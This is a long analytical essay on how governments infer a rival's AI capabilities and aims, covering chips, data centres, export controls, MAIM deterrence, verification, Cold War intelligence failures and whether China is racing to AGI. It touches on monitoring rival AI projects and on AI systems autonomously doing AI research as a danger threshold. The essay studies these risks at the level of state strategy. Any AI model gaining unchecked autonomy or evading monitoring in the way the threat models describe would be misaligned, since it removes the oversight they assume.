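A rival's restraint is evidence of peaceful aims only if the rival was capable of acting otherwise. A Chinese laboratory that doesn't train the largest possible model may not want to, or it may lack the chips. If it lacks the chips, it would hold back whether the state was hostile or benign, so under Bayes' rule the official in the example should keep their estimate at 30 per cent.

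## Technical observation: what an AI programme shows to outsiders

To tell whether a rival is holding back or simply lacks chips, a government has to look at the rival's AI programme. Much of the evidence is physical. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Katzke and Futerman think a foreign government could also monitor energy use, supply chains and what researchers are doing. An analyst with satellite pictures and trade records can therefore learn a good deal about how much computing power a country has, but working out what its leaders want it for is much harder.

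### The indicators

Data centres and their power supply limit how large a model a state can train in a given time, so they are among the better guides to its capability. They show little about what the state uses them for, because the same building can be used to train a new model, run a chatbot for millions of users or rent computing power to banks. High electricity use shows that the machines are running, but not which of these tasks they are doing.

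Chip purchases are ambiguous in the same way. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Known purchases can also make a programme look smaller than it is. Brian Kot explains in an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), that people behind a blacklisted company can set up a new one and keep importing chips until investigators catch up. Analysts who count purchases are therefore most likely to miss those made by buyers with the strongest reasons to conceal them.

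Outsiders can test a published model, especially if the company releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Papers reveal some of the methods. But a release shows only the minimum a laboratory can do, since it may have kept back a better model. Counting hardware can also lead analysts to underestimate a laboratory. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Arnold wants analysts to track chips, but also algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, which satellites can't photograph.

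Openly releasing a model is a small clue that a state doesn't intend it as a secret weapon, since a state that did would be unlikely to let a company release it. But Kot notes that open release can also add to American fears, because the Chinese military can adapt an open model as easily as anyone else.

Hiring can show which problems a laboratory is working on. Researchers' careers sometimes connect a company to the armed forces, but that connection is easy to overinterpret. Kot cites news reports that alleged ties between DeepSeek's researchers and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) may have prompted a round of American chip restrictions, but he found that public evidence linking the company to the PLA was limited. A researcher's old job at a military institute is evidence of their past work, but a company might have hired them because they were good at mathematics.

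Military procurement is better evidence of purpose, because the buyer has to describe what it wants. Kot recounts that researchers at CSET examined 343 AI-related contracts published by the Chinese military in 2020. The military was buying autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare tools, command and control software, automatic target recognition and systems that predict when equipment needs maintenance. Private technology companies made up 60.8 per cent of the 273 suppliers the researchers identified.

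The contracts are good evidence that the PLA wants to use AI in war, but they don't show that Beijing wants AGI. They also predate the current generation of models, and the PLA presumably doesn't publish its most sensitive purchases.

A state's AI budget is a guide to how hard it is pushing, but the total is difficult to calculate when support comes as grants, cheap loans, tax credits and shareholdings. Kot treats all of these as signs that a company is close to the state. A state investment fund backs SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, and that money could serve a weapons programme, an AGI programme or an effort to stop depending on American suppliers.

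Intelligence from inside an organisation could reveal a goal that isn't in any public plan. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, so Beijing may have a clearer view of American companies than Washington has of Chinese ones. But a company's plans aren't necessarily the state's, and a source in a laboratory may know nothing about what the state's leaders would do with a lead in AI. Arnold also warns that a state that fears sabotage might spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

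Outsiders often can't check such intelligence. The phone maker Xiaomi sued over its place on a US Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, and the department removed the company. According to Kot, some analysts suspected that the department had evidence but didn't want to disclose classified intelligence in court. Outsiders couldn't distinguish that from a case in which the department had no evidence.

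### What testing a Chinese model can show

The US government also tests Chinese models directly. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship. These tests are better evidence of capability than a count of chips, because they measure what a model can do. They also help companies and ministries decide whether to use the model.

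These test results are much weaker evidence of the Chinese government's aims. High scores on hacking tasks are equally consistent with offensive and defensive aims. If attackers can easily hijack the model, its developer may have been in a hurry or cared little about security. Answers that repeat the Communist Party's positions are evidence that the state controls political speech, which is a different aim from building AGI.

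Chinese leaders could have ordered a company's model, tolerated it, or learned of it when everyone else did. If they would have allowed its release regardless of their aims, testing the model can't reveal those aims.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

Kot argues that this kind of ambiguity helps drive the competition between the United States and China. His central concept is dual-use distinguishability, meaning how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. When distinguishability is low, a programme meant for commerce or defence looks like preparation for attack. A worried rival then responds to the worst possibility, which intensifies the security dilemma.

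Earlier work mostly treated distinguishability as a property of the technology. On that view, civilian AI is hard to distinguish from military AI because data, algorithms and computing power are useful for almost anything, and a more capable general model can move more easily between civilian and military tasks. Kot objects that technology alone can't explain why Washington worries more about China's rise than about Taiwan, which has long dominated advanced chipmaking. But the comparison supports his argument less than he suggests, because Taiwan's government is also friendly to the United States. American officials would probably worry less about Taiwan even if its civilian and military industries were impossible to separate.

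Kot adds two other levels, the company and the country. Observers judge a company by how closely it works with the armed forces and how much the state controls it. They judge a country by its civil-military integration, which is how far civilian and defence industries share technology, staff and factories, and by how far private business is subordinate to the state. A chip shipment to an independent company in a country with separate civilian and defence industries is less alarming than the same shipment to a company that the army can call on.

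He tests the idea against the history of American export controls on China:

| Period | American view of Chinese industry | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s to 1971 | Any trade would help the military | Near-total embargo |
| 1980s | Separation hardly mattered, because Washington wanted a stronger China | Looser controls and some arms sales |
| 1990s and 2000s | Civilian and military buyers seemed separable | Easier exports to civilian buyers |
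| Under Xi Jinping | Civilian and military buyers seem harder to separate | More blacklisting, then country-wide controls |

American export rules once depended on officials being able to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under a system introduced in 1996, an American company could sell a Chinese civilian buyer a computer of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, but the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million. In 2020 the United States exported an estimated $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use goods to China, 97.9 per cent of them without a licence.

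Kot thinks American officials had been too confident. China's private sector grew in the 1990s, but the state kept important means of controlling it, and some defence conglomerates reorganised themselves as civilian companies to buy foreign technology. He argues that Western observers assumed trade would make China more liberal. If so, the difficulty of telling civilian from military activity first produced false reassurance, and only later alarm.

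Under Xi, China sought to bring civilian technology into the armed forces through a policy of military-civil fusion. The American response is visible in the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations subject to strict export rules. Kot counted 132 Chinese entities listed for military use in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. Military use was the reason for 66 per cent of the Chinese additions.

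The controls of October 2022 went further by restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, two export-control experts whom Kot quotes, say the rule rested on the belief that China's ability to make such chips was a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". Officials who believed this no longer needed to know what a particular buyer intended.

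The history fits Kot's argument, but it can't show how much distinguishability mattered. He acknowledges that a single case limits how far his theory applies elsewhere. Relations were also worsening for other reasons while the list grew. The government's main stated reason for listing Huawei in 2019 was that the company had violated sanctions on Iran, and Kot notes that pressure over trade talks also played a part. An official who already distrusted China would probably have blacklisted more companies and seen more military connections even if Chinese industry hadn't changed.

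The 1980s are the most revealing period. Washington was selling China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because it wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it had little reason to care whether a computer went to civilian or military use. The distinction matters when a government fears what the buyer might do. A government that can't tell the two uses apart keeps whatever trust or suspicion it already had.

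Chinese analysts face the same problem when they look at the United States. Kot cites scholarship finding that public and private institutions are even more intertwined in American defence innovation than in Chinese. American AI companies have also become more willing to work with the military. But his case study covers American perceptions, mainly through English-language sources, so it can't show how Beijing interprets these facts.

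### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman agree that the civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable, and conclude that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to work. They think a project to build superintelligence would be different. With current methods, it would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable AI chips. Satellites and other national means of surveillance could easily spot the construction. Until the project succeeded, the rest of the economy wouldn't depend on it, so inspectors could examine it without seeing much else.

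The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe classify dual-use technologies by how easily their military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how deeply they are integrated into the economy and armed forces. Verifying limits on an indistinguishable technology requires intrusive inspections, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, those inspections will expose other secrets. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it is both indistinguishable and deeply integrated.

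The disagreement is about whether a superintelligence project would be separate from ordinary commercial work. It might be if a government built its own remote laboratory. But Arnold observes that all the major American AI companies have named AGI or superintelligence as their goal, and those companies also sell AI to the public. Their data centres can both serve customers and train more powerful models, so a foreign analyst could find the largest sites and still not know whether any of them belonged to a state project.

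Katzke and Futerman's argument is more useful for ruling out a crash programme than for confirming one. If a crash programme needs an enormous data centre and a thorough search doesn't find one, the programme probably doesn't exist yet. Finding such a data centre is much weaker evidence of a programme, because a commercial company would build one too. The inference from a failed search also depends on current training methods. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that a project would be harder to spot if developers could spread training across many sites or use better algorithms to train with much less computing power.

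Even a clearly identified project wouldn't show how the state meant to use it.

### Watching for the moment of danger

These limits matter most if governments plan to act on what they see. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would disable a rival's threatening AI project before the rival could use it against them. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter bids for dominance, but this works only if states can recognise such a bid.

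Arnold doubts that they could do so reliably. Chips and data centres are imperfect measures of progress, and he expects advances to come in bursts that may be over before an intelligence agency understands them. Frontier development is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories, some of which work at several sites. More spying might make matters worse, because a state that steals information to monitor a rival can also use it to catch up, and the rival can't easily tell which the state is doing.

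Rare events make false alarms a particular problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival has begun a real bid for dominance. An intelligence agency would detect 90 per cent of real bids, but would also sound the alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the bid is real is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32 per cent.

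About two in three alarms would be false, even though the agency is good at its job. For nine in ten alarms to be real, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about half a per cent. Nobody has a record of past superintelligence projects from which to estimate the true rate.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), three RAND researchers' commentary on the proposal, argues that it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the point of danger, so each side would scrutinise the other with near paranoia and "the potential for misperception would become very great". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, which would leave no obvious threshold for an attack. He finds this partly reassuring, since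 leaders who see gradual progress should feel less pressure to strike, but he accepts that they might act on a mistaken belief in a sudden breakthrough.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to both criticisms. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken escalation, but say that the danger comes from developing superintelligence at all and would exist without MAIM. They propose watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. They say that most projections give months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They don't think the line has to be exact, because the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival seems eager to test the limit.

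States would worry about each other's AI projects with or without a doctrine, but a red line against AI systems replacing human researchers is difficult to observe. A data centre full of AI systems designing their successors could look from outside much like one full of AI systems writing software for customers. Inside a laboratory, AI systems could move gradually from helping human researchers to replacing them. An observer would probably need access to the laboratory's records or staff to know that it had crossed the line.

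The two sides also interpret the protection of AI projects very differently. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival protects its AI projects against sabotage, and ignores warnings and requests for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. A Chinese analyst who applied Hendrycks and Khoja's test could take the defensive measures Mazarr recommends as a sign of aggression, particularly if Washington had also refused inspections.

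### What verification could reveal

Verification lets a state check a rival's promise without trusting the rival. For nuclear weapons, it often relied on physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how this worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, but their warheads differed, so inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons coming from the warheads and tell the missiles apart.

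Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent test for whether a system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty on how AI behaves, but less of one for a treaty that limits the size of training runs or the location of chips, which are easier to measure.

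Most of the proposals concern things of that sort. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellite surveillance with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. Hendrycks and Khoja list checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and describe early work on them as promising. According to Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI visibly different, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This would address Kot's problem directly, if the members didn't cheat by running military tasks on civilian machines.

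How reliable the checks have to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Katzke and Futerman argue that they could be far from perfect, because both sides would much prefer mutual restraint to a race. Suppose that a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the rival races. It should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the rival is complying is more than 11 per cent. But if being left behind is worth −100, because the winner would dominate the loser, the state needs to be about 93 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that the loser would be at the winner's mercy, but they also argue that racing threatens a state's survival, which would lower the required probability.

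Successful checks would mainly show compliance. Inspectors could tell from the neutron detector which missile they were looking at, but not whether Moscow planned to use it. Similarly, an inspection might establish that a Chinese data centre had trained no model above an agreed size, but not whether China's leaders had given up on AGI, were waiting for better algorithms or had never wanted it.

A state's willingness to accept intrusive inspections can be a costly signal of its aims, as in the earlier Bayes example. But such evidence can go out of date. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and years of compliance don't show what either side will do without those limits.

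## Historical cases: weapons programmes judged after the archives opened

Nobody outside Beijing can check an estimate of China's AI aims against the Chinese government's files. For older weapons programmes, historians can compare what one government believed with what its rival was doing, because wars ended, regimes fell or secrecy lapsed. The records are uneven, however, as the United States has declassified most of its missile estimates from around 1960, but Moscow still keeps its biological weapons decisions secret.

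### The German atomic bomb

The United States and Britain built an atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get one first. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Houghton describes a belief that Germany was well ahead of the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme. There were good reasons for this belief. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and according to HistoryNet, Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States. When the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need, the Germans quickly repaired it.

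All of this was evidence that Germany could start a bomb programme, and the Allies feared that it had. But by the end of 1942 the Germans had judged that a bomb project would probably fail, according to the Nuclear Museum. They continued their research but never organised it on an industrial scale. The Allies were therefore wrong about both Germany's capability and its intention.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, into Europe behind the advancing troops to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where several leading German physicists worked at the university. They refused to talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read their papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos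 Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he attributed the success to arriving before anyone could remove or alter the documents. Governments can rarely get to a rival's documents this way without invading.

The discovery came eight months before the first American test but didn't stop the project, which by then had other justifications, including the war with Japan. It also didn't make American analysts good at judging bomb programmes in general. After overestimating the German threat, they underestimated the Soviet one, for which they had no captured laboratory papers. Houghton notes that the Soviet Union got its bomb almost four years sooner than American experts expected.

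### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik. In December American intelligence agencies concluded that the missile programme might be a crash effort. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have organised mass production. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, recounts that a CIA paper accepted the claim as fact in June 1959.

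The agencies soon dropped the idea of a crash programme, because the Soviets were testing fewer missiles than expected. A panel of outside experts had predicted 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, and by late August there had been 15. But the agencies still forecast a large force. The table compares their forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The September 1961 figures come from the estimate reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the others come from Parkinson and Potter.

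| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | ICBM launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | |

The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so the analysts reasonably assumed the Soviets would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was cumbersome and couldn't hold its fuel for long, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. The agencies didn't know about this intention, so they overestimated Soviet capability.

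The agencies also disagreed about why the Soviet Union wanted the missiles. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought it wanted decisive superiority, while most of the others expected it to build a force big enough to deter the United States and to strike first if war seemed imminent. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, told his director that the February 1960 estimate was controversial mainly because the agencies couldn't agree on the Soviet goal. They had almost no launchers to count, so each agency's forecast depended heavily on the goal it assumed.

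By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range, which was evidence that the Soviet missile force was smaller than forecast. Inlow estimated that a force of the forecast size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was incomplete. This was possible, because spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights ended. That August the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 missiles.

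The first usable satellite photographs arrived the same month. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In May 1961 the CIA recorded a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the West, that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was pretending to have a force that barely existed. That summer, satellites photographed the first sites that analysts could firmly identify as ICBM complexes. On 6 September General Charles Cabell of the CIA wrote, in a memo later published by the U.S. State Department, that the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high. Two weeks later the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25, and their new forecast for mid-1963 proved correct.

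The Air Force dissented again, and its forecast for mid-1963 was still nearly three times too high, although the forecast had fallen by about 60 per cent since February 1960. Like the two officials in the earlier Bayes example, the Air Force and the CIA revised their estimates in the same direction on the same evidence and still disagreed.

Photographs of launchers couldn't settle what Soviet leaders wanted. In September 1961, the agencies still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. A later estimate, also published by the U.S. State Department, gave that belief some support by putting the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. There was less support for the Air Force's belief that the Soviets were seeking superiority. In the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), the agencies saw no evidence that the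 Soviets were trying even to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons.

The correction came too late to prevent an American build-up. John F. Kennedy was among the senators who had supported the Air Force generals' warnings. As president, he asked Congress in March 1961 for more missile submarines and greater capacity to produce missiles, and he didn't reverse these increases when the gap turned out not to exist.

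### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks in front of journalists and converted the facilities. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme a few months earlier, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

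Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that one reason the Soviet Union continued its programme was distrust of Nixon's announcement that the United States would end its own. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still at work, usually claiming that the Pentagon had moved the research to universities and companies. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons facilities that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so he saw the facilities much as the army had left them.

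The Americans were telling the truth when they said they would give up biological weapons, but their signal was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Washington had concluded that the weapons had little military use, so it lost little by renouncing them. A government planning a secret programme could have destroyed its old stocks too. The convention couldn't settle whether the Americans had ended their programme, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from the British draft.

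The United States also undermined its own signal. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information about American weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a covert offensive programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

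How much the deception mattered is disputed. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), which reports on a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says Soviet officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. But after interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He adds that Soviet intelligence never found a US site where such a programme could have been running. Both claims could be true, since the false belief could have increased anthrax production without being the reason for the whole programme.

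Several people had other reasons to want the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics and knew that Soviet leaders paid more readily for weapons than for medicines. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to win over officers who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The claim that the Americans had a secret programme helped both men's arguments, whether or not they believed it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped. If so, many scientists were misinformed while some of their superiors were not, and "Soviet disbelief" partly describes what officials told their subordinates. Because the files are closed, nobody can say how senior the people were who really doubted that the Americans had stopped.

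Western governments faced the opposite problem. The Soviet Union appeared to be complying with the convention because it had signed it, while its programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The secret began to come out in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, though he had received a memo about it in May 1990. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, has translated the memo. Accurate information corrected the Western belief but didn't end the programme.

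### Iraq and the United States before 2003

*Chronic Misperception and International Conflict*, by Charles Duelfer and Stephen Dyson (2011), examines a case in which both the United States and Iraq were wrong. Duelfer had been a senior United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq, and after the American invasion he led the search for Saddam Hussein's weapons. He could therefore question people on both sides, but he had taken part in the events himself, and some of the Iraqis were prisoners with reasons to shape their stories.

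In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including probably 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They expected it to have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. Duelfer's team reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's capability but closer to the truth about its intentions. The team concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to make such weapons again once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan.

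Iraq was telling the truth when it declared in December 2002 that it had no weapons stockpiles, but Washington treated the declaration as another lie. Iraq had lied to inspectors before, and it couldn't prove that the weapons were gone because it had destroyed many of them in secret and kept poor records. United Nations inspectors, who had returned the month before, also found no stockpiles, but officials who were sure that the weapons existed could explain this as successful hiding. The Air Force had used the same argument about Soviet missiles in 1960. Satellites tested the argument then, but the invasion of Iraq cut the inspections short.

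Saddam's main errors were about American beliefs and intentions. Duelfer and Dyson find that he overrated American intelligence agencies and mistakenly assumed that Washington knew he had no weapons, so he took its accusations as a pretext. He also thought the United States should see a secular Iraq as a natural partner against Iran and Islamist movements. He wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons, which gave him a reason not to be fully open, and he misjudged how Washington would interpret his lack of openness.

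### How long the errors lasted

| Mistaken belief | Type of error | When the facts changed | What corrected it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany was close to a bomb | Capability and intention | End of 1942 | Captured papers, 1944 | 2 years |
| The Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs in large numbers | Capability, because of an unknown decision | About 1958 | Satellites and a spy, 1961 | 3 years |
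| The United States still had a secret biological programme | Intention | 1969 | No known correction | Unknown |
| The Soviet Union was complying with the convention | Intention | In breach from 1975, when it took effect | A defector, 1989 | 14 years |
| Iraq had chemical weapons stockpiles | Capability | 1991 | Occupation and search, 2003–04 | 13 years |

Corrections to these beliefs came from photographs, captured papers, a search of occupied territory and people who had worked inside the system. None came from the rival's own statements. The quickest were about large projects, which fits the argument that a frontier AI programme would be hard to hide. But the Soviet biological programme was also large, and it stayed hidden much longer because so much of it looked like civilian science.

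The two true signals that rivals disbelieved, Nixon's renunciation and Iraq's declaration, were both claims that something no longer existed. Such claims are hard to prove because a state can't display the absence of a secret laboratory the way it can display a missile. Both governments had also given their rivals false information in the past. A government trying to show that it has no hidden AGI project would face the same difficulty, and any earlier deception about AI would make it worse.

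### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

The missile gap was an argument among intelligence agencies, but political leaders often judge a rival's intentions on different evidence, as Yarhi-Milo found in the archival study described earlier. She tested whether observers inferred intentions from the adversary's military strength, doctrine or costly actions. No single indicator explained every observer's inferences. She proposes that different observers concentrate on different indicators, which she calls selective attention.

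Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw Soviet involvement in the Horn of Africa as a sign of expansionist aims, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw it as opportunism. Carter changed his mind sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which was too dramatic to overlook. Reagan's view of Soviet intentions softened during his meetings with Gorbachev, but his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, remained unconvinced. The intelligence agencies were slower than Reagan to see a change because they concentrated on Soviet forces, which changed more slowly than Soviet policy.

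Neither habit is reliably better. Reagan's meetings helped him see a real change, but Neville Chamberlain drew misplaced confidence from meeting Hitler. The missile gap complicates Yarhi-Milo's account, because the agencies did focus on weapons but relied on assumptions about Soviet aims when they had few weapons to count. Parkinson and Potter add that the dissents in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services, suggesting that motive as well as expertise shaped them.

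These cases are famous for their mistakes, so they can't show how often governments misjudge each other. Jervis saw the same limit in his own cases. The comparison with AI is also limited because missile launchers had one obvious purpose and were ordered by a state, whereas companies build most frontier AI, for customers as well as governments. Even if China opened its archives, a historian might find no equivalent of the Soviet missile decision of 1958, because China's leaders may never have made one.

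## Documents and conduct: is China racing to AGI?

China's archives are closed, but its government publishes plans and instructions to its own officials, and the heads of its AI companies talk openly about their goals. Anyone can check the belief that China is racing to AGI against this record. Published plans would presumably omit a secret AGI project, just as published Soviet plans did not reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme. But an order to provincial officials is harder to fake than a speech to foreign delegates, because a misleading order would misdirect thousands of the government's own staff.

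### The American claim and who makes it

The belief in its plainest form dates from November 2024, when the USCC made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation and Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In Obsolete, Lovely counted only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. On China's aims, he found little beyond its wish for an AI industry that could withstand American containment. He also found elementary mistakes, such as a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These mistakes are a reason to doubt the commission's technical judgement, but it could still be right about China.

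The commission had every reason to cite evidence of a Chinese race if it had any, so the lack of it counts against the claim. How much it counts depends on how well Beijing could hide a programme. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official puts the chance of a Chinese crash programme at 20 per cent. The official thinks the commission would have had something to cite in 50 per cent of cases if the programme existed, and in 5 per cent if it didn't. After reading a report with no evidence, the official should lower the estimate to

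(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.86 ≈ 12 per cent.

If Beijing were so good at secrecy that the 50 per cent should be 10, the estimate would fall only to 19 per cent.

Later official statements are less specific than Helberg's. The Trump administration's 2025 plan, America's AI Action Plan, states an American goal, that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as quoted by Lawfare. In September 2026 President Trump made a claim about capability, putting the American lead over China at about a year, and used it to argue against heavy regulation, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026). Kuiken's 2025 remark that everyone is heading for AGI comes closest to Helberg's, and both men sat on the same commission.

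By November 2026, Trump was using "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so a search of his recent speeches for the word will find passages about ordinary AI. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change. At a summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

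Fewer officials have explicitly claimed that China is racing to AGI than have spoken generally of a race. Industry also helped spread the general talk in Washington, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024, even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the best-known essay urging America to reach superintelligence first, didn't describe China as racing. In Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, he warned that China could compete "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", evidently thinking that the Chinese Communist Party hadn't yet done so.

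### Three claims in one

"China is racing to AGI" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

- China wants to lead the world in AI. A national plan with that goal would be enough to show it.
- China wants AGI. This needs evidence that people who can commit the state's resources have general, human-level systems in mind, and it matters whether they are national leaders, a city government or the head of a company.
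- China is running a state crash programme to get AGI first. That needs signs of urgency and concentration, such as a deadline, or a decision to give one project first call on chips, money and people.

The Manhattan Project proposal makes most sense if the third claim is true, but other policies can be justified by weaker claims. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Amodei's argument requires only that Chinese developers keep going while American developers slow down, and the Chinese developers might do so to gain market share.

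### What the national plans ask for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country's AI "world-leading" by 2030. Lovely infers from the plan's economic targets that China was planning normal industrial growth. The State Council wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion by his conversion. A commercial forecast he cites put the American market in that year at $224 billion and the Chinese one at $155 billion.

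This is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence against the second. The revenue target was set in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when few officials anywhere were planning for AGI, so the people who set it probably weren't choosing growth over AGI.

The AI+ plan of August 2025 is more informative, because by then Chinese officials had seen what large models could do. The State Council wanted AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Officials could make much progress towards these targets with existing models.

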